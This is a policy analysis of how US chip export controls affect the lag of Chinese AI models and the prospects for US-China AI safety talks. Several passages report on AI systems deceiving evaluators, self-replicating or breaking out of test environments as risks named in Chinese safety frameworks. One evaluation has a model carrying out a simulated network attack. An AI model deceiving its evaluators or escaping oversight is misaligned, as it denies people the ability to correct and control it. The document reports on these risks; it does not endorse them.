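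CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that this model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from the previous December. That six-month lag is two months shorter than V4's, and in hacking the lag was only four months. This result doesn't look like an attempt to exaggerate the American lead, either.

### Why some measures show almost no gap

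Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that in March 2026 the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind the best American one on Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, so the Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, was about 40 points behind. On Arena's scale, voters prefer a model with a 40-point lead about 56% of the time.

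The percentage means very little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena had set all its scores 1,000 points lower, the same 40-point gap would be 8%. By Stanford's measure, the gap had grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was 0.4%, or about 6 points, behind. Voters also tend to ask questions that many models can answer well, so Arena is a poor guide to performance on the hardest tasks.

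Percentage gaps in test scores have a similar problem. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 scored 90%, a gap of only 6 points, but V4 made two and a half times as many mistakes.

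### From Kimi K3 to the autumn

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at one kind of coding. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that some analysts thought it could narrow the American lead to weeks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated that K3 was about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. More than half of Artificial Analysis's index is agentic work and fairly short coding tasks, which Chinese developers have concentrated on. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 did worse than an American model that was seven months old. In *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*,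 Zvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall and guessed six.

American companies soon released stronger models. K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August, Kimi K3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. By late November, the best Chinese model on the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so the August and November scores aren't directly comparable, and K3.1 Pro is presumably no worse than K3. Estimates of how many months Chinese models lag are more informative.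 Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August, is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and says the gap has probably widened since.

| Evaluator | Chinese models compared | Period | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best model on each day | 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 |
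| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Measurements of open-weight models are a reasonable cross-check, since nearly all the leading ones are Chinese. Epoch AI found that they lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag is four months if an open model counts as having caught up when an older closed model's advantage could be due to chance, and six months if the open model has to score higher. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September, a Mozilla report put the lag at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

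All of these figures use release dates, but American companies often have a better unreleased model. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. So the American lead is probably a little longer than the table shows.

### Why a large shortage of compute costs only months

American companies have perhaps 16 times as much compute for training as Chinese ones, yet Chinese models lag by well under a year. The compute used to train the best models grows so quickly that even a large gap in compute can correspond to a short lag.

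What matters is effective compute, meaning the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. If the best American developers have *R* times as much of it as the Chinese, and both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then Chinese developers have today what the Americans had when they were *R* times smaller. Growing by a factor of *R* takes *L* years, where *g* to the power *L* equals *R*. Therefore

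lag in years = log(*R*) / log(*g*)

Suppose *R* is 10. If chips alone give fourfold growth a year and methods don't improve, *g* is 4 and the lag is about 20 months. If both sides also have better methods that triple efficiency every year, *g* is 12 and the lag is about 11 months. If *R* is 16 and *g* is 12, the lag is a little over 13 months, almost exactly ChinaTalk's estimate of the lead that compute alone should give.

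Measuring the lag in months can be misleading, because when AI progress speeds up, a Chinese developer's models can fall much further behind in capability even if the lag in months stays the same. By the same formula, if the lag stays at seven months while *g* rises from 4 to 12, the American advantage in effective compute grows from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold.

The formula holds *R* constant, but *R* will rise if China's supply grows more slowly than America's. It also treats compute as one pool, although a developer needs its training chips in one place and has to divide the rest between experiments and customers. A shortage of chips can also slow the improvement of methods, because developers who run fewer experiments make fewer discoveries. The formula also leaves out talent, data and, most importantly, copying, which may be the main reason the measured lag is about half of the 13 months.

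### How Chinese developers make up for missing compute

The simplest form of help is published methods. Chinese developers learn from American research and, because many of them publish their own, from each other. Z.ai's GLM-5, for example, uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which saves computing by having the model attend to only part of a long text at each step. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, Z.ai was already using DeepSeek's training recipes. Open-weight releases help more, because another company can take the finished model and continue training it without paying for the initial run. American companies do this too, and the coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one.

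Distillation lets a Chinese developer benefit from compute it does not have, because an American company's chips produce part of the developer's training data. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and also concluded that Chinese developers train their models on American models' answers, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to its own changes to the model's architecture.

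Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation helps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), thinks it matters mostly for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. Limits on compute matter more for pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities. If he is right, distillation can speed up updates between big releases but can't replace big training runs.

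Developers can now train equally capable models with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4. It still scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, where 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. GPT-5 scored only 4 or 5 points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking with perhaps 16 times the compute, although the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative.

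Scarcity probably pushed Chinese companies to economise. Some people conclude that the controls therefore backfired, but American companies gain from efficiency too. They can read what DeepSeek publishes and use any savings to train larger models. Chinese developers also build larger models when they can. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Moonshot rents much of its compute abroad, which has also helped keep the lag short.

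### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had trained with less compute. A month later Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that American companies could put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

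The three statements fit the estimates of China's chip supply. Although companies may complain about chips to excuse a weaker product or to get more government support, DeepSeek had little reason to advertise a weakness in its own model.

Newer reporting covers the rule of 19 November 2026 on renting chips abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Moonshot who says the company expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas compute. Chips available in China could not make up the difference. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, K4 would come out in January 2027, but the person now expects it around the middle of that year.

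Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but it is also late. The new rule is very unlikely to have caused the delay, because it took effect less than two weeks before the month ended. One of Reuters' sources partly blames the safeguards that American companies have built against distillation, but thinks the rule could now push the release into 2027. Moonshot has responded to the safeguards by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

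Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, told VOA that the effect will vary by company. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks China's industry could become less vulnerable to restrictions over time.

### How much of the lag comes from the controls

Under mid-range assumptions, the controls had cut China's total compute by about a quarter by the end of 2025. Under other assumptions, the cut was almost nothing or about half. The formula converts these cuts into months added to the lag.

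| Compute China has left | Months added if *g* = 12 | Months added if *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 6.7 | 12.0 |

China's compute shortage is worse for training than overall, so the middle row may be more accurate for frontier models than the top one. The bottom row would attribute nearly all of the lag to the controls, or more than all of it, which is hard to believe because the largest American cloud companies also invest several times as much as the Chinese ones. From the table, I estimate that the controls account for two to four months of the lag, but one month or six would not be surprising.

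The history of the lag doesn't show whether the controls slowed Chinese AI, because Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the first controls, and has no earlier period for comparison. The lag was longest in May 2024, not long after Chinese companies lost legal access to the H800, and it shrank while Washington tightened the rules. Over the same period, Chinese developers got better at distillation and rented more and more chips abroad, so the controls may still have kept them from catching up further.

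Moonshot's next release will be better evidence, because the company made its forecast in advance. If K4 appears in January after all, the new rule will have had little effect. If it appears in summer, and Moonshot has lost its overseas chips, the rule will have delayed one leading developer by about half a year. Even then, China's overall lag would grow by less if DeepSeek or Z.ai released a strong model on Huawei's chips in the meantime.

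### What a delay of a few months does to the danger

Chip controls may delay a capability in China, but they could prevent it permanently only if the compute it needs stayed out of reach, and better methods keep reducing that amount. If efficiency triples every year, a developer with a tenth of the compute a model needs today could train it in about two years with the same chips.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose an American model can find serious flaws in common software, and companies need nine months to fix most of them. If an equivalent Chinese open-weight model appears after five months, attackers have four months to use it before most of the flaws are fixed. If the controls delay that model by another three months, attackers have only one month. But if nobody fixes the flaws, the same attacks happen three months later. Dangerous biological knowledge is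 harder to prepare for, because vaccines or better screening of DNA orders could take years.

The relevant measure here is how long China will take to match today's best American model, which can be longer than the lag in the earlier table. Before the new rule, scaling01 projected that Moonshot or Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview's general score around the end of December 2026, almost nine months after that model was announced.

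Particular abilities can spread sooner. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The best American models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts. K3 was also much weaker at the hardest part of another test, which requires taking full control of a program through a known flaw. It succeeded in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models averaged 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible, since American companies try to block requests for this kind of attack, which leaves little for others to copy.

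The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-run company would be harder for K3 to attack. But K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did. The Chinese developer Z.ai did delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

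Attackers often don't need the best model. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the network test that K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone gives it initial access to their network. A six-month delay to China's next flagship model would make little difference to this kind of crime, because the models already available are good enough.

Chip controls have more effect on how many copies of a model someone can run. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 4 bits, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, which fits in three eight-chip servers of H100s. A criminal group could rent those servers, and an army could buy them from smugglers. Running hundreds of thousands of agents at once, to search for flaws in every important program or to do AI research around the clock, takes far more chips. A Chinese developer that matched the best American model would still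 have far fewer copies of its own model at work. As AI does more of the research on its successors, having fewer copies could put that developer behind again.

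## How does Beijing see the controls, and what does it want from AI safety talks?

The controls have probably put Chinese models a few months further behind. Beijing sees them as an attempt to contain China, and Chinese state media now describe American proposals to slow AI down in much the same way. But China has its own policies on AI risks, including loss of control, so it could have reasons to cooperate on safety even if it resents the chip controls.

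### How Chinese officials describe the controls

The US Commerce Department announced a rule on renting chips abroad on 16 November 2026, and two Chinese ministries condemned it the next day. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also complained of "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for applying American law to companies in other countries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

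In these reports, the two ministries complained about trade and development. Neither mentioned weapons, which are Washington's main reason for the controls, and neither threatened to stop talking about AI safety.

China had already linked the two subjects in October 2023, in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposes testing AI systems according to their risk. It also says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Global Times reported at the time that BIS had tightened its chip rules the day before. China must have drafted the text earlier, so the wording is very unlikely to be a response to that update, but it may be a response to the original 2022 controls. According to Global Times, Liu Bochao, an official at China's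 industry ministry, later asked how countries could govern AI together if barriers and mistrust already kept them from developing it together.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a milder version of the argument. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, asks Washington not to view every aspect of AI governance through "technological containment". *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published in September, argues that American policy is contradictory because Washington wants to discuss the dangers of frontier AI with China while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat. Xiao doesn't make lifting the controls a condition for talks, but suggests that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before them. Two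 months later, the remote-access rule took effect the week Trump travelled to China.

Chinese state media have gone further. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). After Amodei called in September for slowing AI down, China Daily described the American companies' proposals as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Their suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's essay combines a slowdown with measures to widen the US lead.

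### What American officials have said

Beijing can support its view by quoting American officials. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in a speech that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said this was no longer enough, and that in advanced logic and memory chips the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

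He then praised the sanctions on Russia, saying they had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. Lamb (2022) discussed the speech that November in an opinion piece for CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster.

The Trump administration has made similar statements, including an appeal to "technological superiority" in the H200 rule. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. After meeting Xi Jinping later that month, Trump said he still intended to outpace China in advanced AI.

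US officials reply that the controls are narrow. In the same 2022 speech, Sullivan talked about "a select few technologies" and promised measures tailored to national security. The Biden administration often described its approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. Most trade with China continues, including sales of weaker chips.

But controls on a few products can affect a whole economy. Sullivan picked out computing, biotechnology and clean energy because he thought about 80% of America's success would depend on 20% of technologies. The chip rules also apply to ordinary Chinese companies as well as military suppliers, and Beijing wants AI to be a new source of economic growth. So the controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI as a whole, even though they fall short of full containment, and a Chinese official could understand them correctly and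 still object.

### What China is doing about AI risks

China's most detailed official document on AI safety is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A standards committee supervised by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has published a new version every September since 2024. The first version said that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to CNA. The second added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) also found growing concern in the second version about people abusing open-source models, the kind most Chinese developers release.

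Version 3.0, from September 2026, names AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators or breaks out of a test environment. These dangers also worry researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Version 3.0 also recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to examine a model in training, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in the Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

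China's binding rules mostly concern what AI systems may tell the public. Developers must register their models and get approval before release, but the law doesn't require them to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. This may be changing. A policy from May 2026 tells developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Regulators are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that the standard would be the world's first of its kind.

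In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in Paris. The United States, Britain and others had set up government institutes to test AI models and formed a network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the association as a bid to take part in that network. The association is made up of existing organisations and draws on their expertise. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, see its creation as a pivotal step but say it still faces substantial challenges within China.

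Shanghai AI Lab, a government-supported laboratory, does some of the most technical safety work. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets a "yellow line" for each risk as an early warning, and a "red line" beyond which developers should suspend work on a model or stop deploying it. None of the models the lab tested had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. An update by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) covers cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control.

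The lab also builds its own models, so it may end up judging its competitors. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found little public evidence that the lab can demand to see a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, does have some influence over standards. He chairs a new working group on AI safety, and at its first meeting he suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

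Senior leaders talk about these risks too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's top seven officials warned at Davos in early 2025 against unrestrained competition in AI. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same speech he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", the phrase his officials use to criticize the chip controls.

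### Growth, control and catching up

China's leaders also want companies and households to adopt AI quickly. The government's AI+ initiative aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) argues that the Chinese debate weighs speed against control, whereas Americans mostly weigh speed against safety. The Communist Party wants rapid adoption without losing its command of information and social order. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, the American organisation that hosted Sullivan's 2022 speech.

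In a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, described six kinds of AI risk. He started with political security, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology. At the same time, China was rejecting US calls to slow AI development (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

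Chen also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as sources of new cybersecurity risks, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'*. If the most dangerous hacking tools are American, catching up looks to Beijing like a way to make China safer, and the chip controls seem to put China at greater risk, even if they improve safety elsewhere.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI also found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any of their releases over the past year. Graylin and colleagues report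 that developers generally treat safety as compliance with government rules.

Beijing has shown that it can delay AI products. In 2023, Chinese developers held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finished its rules on generative AI. Those rules were largely about political content, so the episode doesn't show that Beijing would delay a product because a model might escape human control.

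### What China might want from talks

Beijing had not published an agenda for the renewed talks by September 2026, as Xiao acknowledged. Xiao would start with criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, then try to agree on testing methods and emergency contacts for serious incidents. Graylin and colleagues likewise think proposals to counter shared enemies have better prospects than proposals about loss of control.

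None of these measures would limit how capable AI models become, though they could reduce misuse and keep an accident from turning into a conflict. A shared slowdown is a much bigger request, and neither Beijing nor Trump has shown any interest in one.

China also wants more say in writing the rules. In July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The organisation is based in Shanghai and mainly offers developing countries training and help with using AI.

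### Would China cooperate?

The most hopeful view is that China takes the risks of AI seriously and would cooperate if the United States made a reasonable offer. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements that support this. For example, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. It was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection doesn't show how common they are.

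In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took a more systematic approach, comparing 44 American and Chinese government and company documents line by line. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. They left out international declarations, so the agreement is less likely to be diplomatic politeness. But they collected the documents in April 2024, before the first version of China's safety framework. Some of the strongest agreement was also on everyday matters such as transparency, which doesn't imply that the two governments agree about whether to slow AI down.

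A more suspicious view is that China uses safety talks to get technology. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* argues that the 2023 Initiative used the language of AI safety partly to protect China's access to AI. In private meetings in Shanghai, Chinese contacts most often asked Graylin for the US to remove companies such as Alibaba and Tencent from its restriction lists. They also wanted access to TSMC, which would remove one of the main limits on Chinese chips.

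Several developers told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more compute, because companies short of chips cut corners on testing. A shortage could limit some tests, but companies don't need more chips to publish results they already have. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results.

The suspicious view has weaknesses too. Graylin's contacts were describing what they wanted from the United States in general, so their list doesn't show that Beijing would refuse a safety agreement without these concessions. Beijing also kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved, which it wouldn't have done if it wanted American chips above all else.

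China's official statements fit better with a third possibility, that it will accept safety measures unless they lock it into second place. The Straits Times reports that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could keep it from catching up. When a reporter asked about Amodei's proposals, the Foreign Ministry, Zhao notes, criticised talk of a Chinese threat but took no position on any particular way of slowing AI, which leaves it room to accept one.

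Whether Beijing would accept a limit would then depend heavily on its design. Suppose the United States has 16 times as much training compute as China. If both countries halved theirs, the United States would still have 16 times as much. If they instead agreed to an equal ceiling of twice China's current compute, China could double its compute while the United States would have to give up seven-eighths of its own. A government determined not to stay behind would reject the halving and might sign the equal ceiling, but Washington would almost certainly refuse that ceiling.

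Beijing doesn't seem to object to export controls in principle, since by October 2026 it had introduced its own on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* did not expect those controls to end the release of open-weight models.

People in China probably want different things from the talks. Some scientists worry that AI could cause human extinction, while Alibaba and Tencent want to get off US government lists. But the leadership decides, and so far it has mostly acted as if its priority were to avoid being held back.

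### What would settle it

Different American offers should get different answers, depending on which view is right.

| American offer | If China takes the risks seriously | If China is after technology | If China refuses to be kept behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and shared tests, with the chip controls unchanged | Accepts and puts them to use | Stalls or asks for chips | Accepts |
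| Both countries cut training compute by the same percentage | Negotiates seriously | Asks for chips | Refuses |
| Both countries accept the same ceiling on training compute | Accepts | Asks for chips | Accepts |

Washington has tried only something like the first offer. In September 2026 China agreed to further talks and to a communication channel for AI incidents while the controls stayed in place. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Beijing wants technology in return for everything, because a communication channel requires China to give up almost nothing.

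Restrictions that hold back China's own AI developers, adopted without a foreign government asking for them, would be better evidence. China could make the framework's provisions on loss of control binding, or give Shanghai AI Lab the power to test DeepSeek's models before release. The clearest sign would be if regulators delayed a Chinese flagship model because it had deceived its evaluators, since that would slow China down and bring it no chips. The mandatory standard for AI agents could be an early sign, depending on whether it covers deception and escape or mostly content and data protection.

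### Public statements and private views

Chinese officials have reasons to exaggerate in public. Condemning every new American rule may help them bargain, and praising human control of AI makes China look responsible to the developing countries it wants to lead. Their writing for each other is probably more revealing. Chen's essay, published in a magazine affiliated with the internet regulator, put the regime's security first. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he says that AI must stay under human control.

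Graylin's contacts said privately that tariffs bothered them less than before and that export controls and restriction lists were now their main grievance. They were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. People close to China's regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful and called Xi's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking. Their views may differ partly because Triolo concentrated on the institutions that study and test for AI risks.

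Private contacts can also be wrong. Heads of Chinese AI companies said in July that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, while Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the best ones. Developers also have a commercial reason to tell American visitors that safety requires more chips.

Chinese and American experts have met unofficially for years, and Xiao has seen many on both sides share the same worries about where AI is heading. But Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who understand frontier AI best work in companies and universities, while government officials make the decisions. Agreement among experts could make a deal easier to write, but it is poor evidence that Beijing would sign one.

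## Have the controls stopped the two governments from talking about AI safety?

The American and Chinese governments have held formal talks on AI at least twice, in May 2024 and September 2026, and their presidents have discussed it at several summits. The chip controls were in force the whole time, so they don't make talks impossible. It is harder to tell whether the controls delayed the talks or kept them from achieving more.

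### The talks under Biden

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Washington had tightened the chip controls four weeks earlier, ending sales of the H800. Between the new controls and the meeting, China joined the United States and more than 20 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

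The one-day talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The choice of delegates suggests that Washington wanted to discuss technology and Beijing wanted to discuss relations between the two countries.

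The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese diplomats complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry, and their ministry made a point of mentioning this afterwards. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round, and the Biden administration never held one.

The Geneva meeting is probably the best evidence that the controls get in the way, because it was short, the controls took up part of it, and no second meeting followed. But the two governments cooperated on AI in other ways that year. Each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, though neither was binding. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on, because neither country was known to be planning to hand that decision to AI.

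Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. No AI talks followed, but Biden had only seven weeks left in office, so there might have been none anyway.

Beijing sometimes breaks off talks to punish Washington. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. In July 2024, two months after the AI talks in Geneva, it suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. When Washington restricted memory chips that December, Beijing retaliated with trade restrictions. It could have suspended AI talks over chips in the same way if it saw them as a favour to the United States, but it has never announced that it was doing so.

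### From the trade truce to an AI dialogue

In Trump's first year back in office, the two governments mostly argued about trade. His administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, during a tariff war, and allowed them again in July. Neither decision led to talks on AI.

On 30 October 2025, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and approved a trade truce. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reports that the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57% to 47% and paused an expansion of its export control list. China paused its newest restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals that many high-tech products need. Xi also proposed AI as one of several areas for cooperation, but the White House's response was unclear.

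When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two sides had a proposed framework for governing AI but signed nothing, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). Washington had opened the way to H200 sales four months earlier, in its largest loosening of the controls so far. But none of the ten approved Chinese buyers had received a chip by the summit, so its outcome is a poor test of whether selling China more chips makes it more cooperative.

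AI talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi visited Washington. China's Commerce Ministry called the AI discussion the first under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

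The presidents sounded much further apart in public. On the morning of their summit, 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. The US kept the controls, but Xi still accepted the incident channel.

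The two governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, promised another exchange in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also said the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The overall similarity is still encouraging because, according to The Diplomat, several informal deals in 2025 fell apart when the two sides disagreed about what the terms were.

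The incident channel needs a lot of preparation before it can work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, the consultant who criticises the controls, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would probably qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

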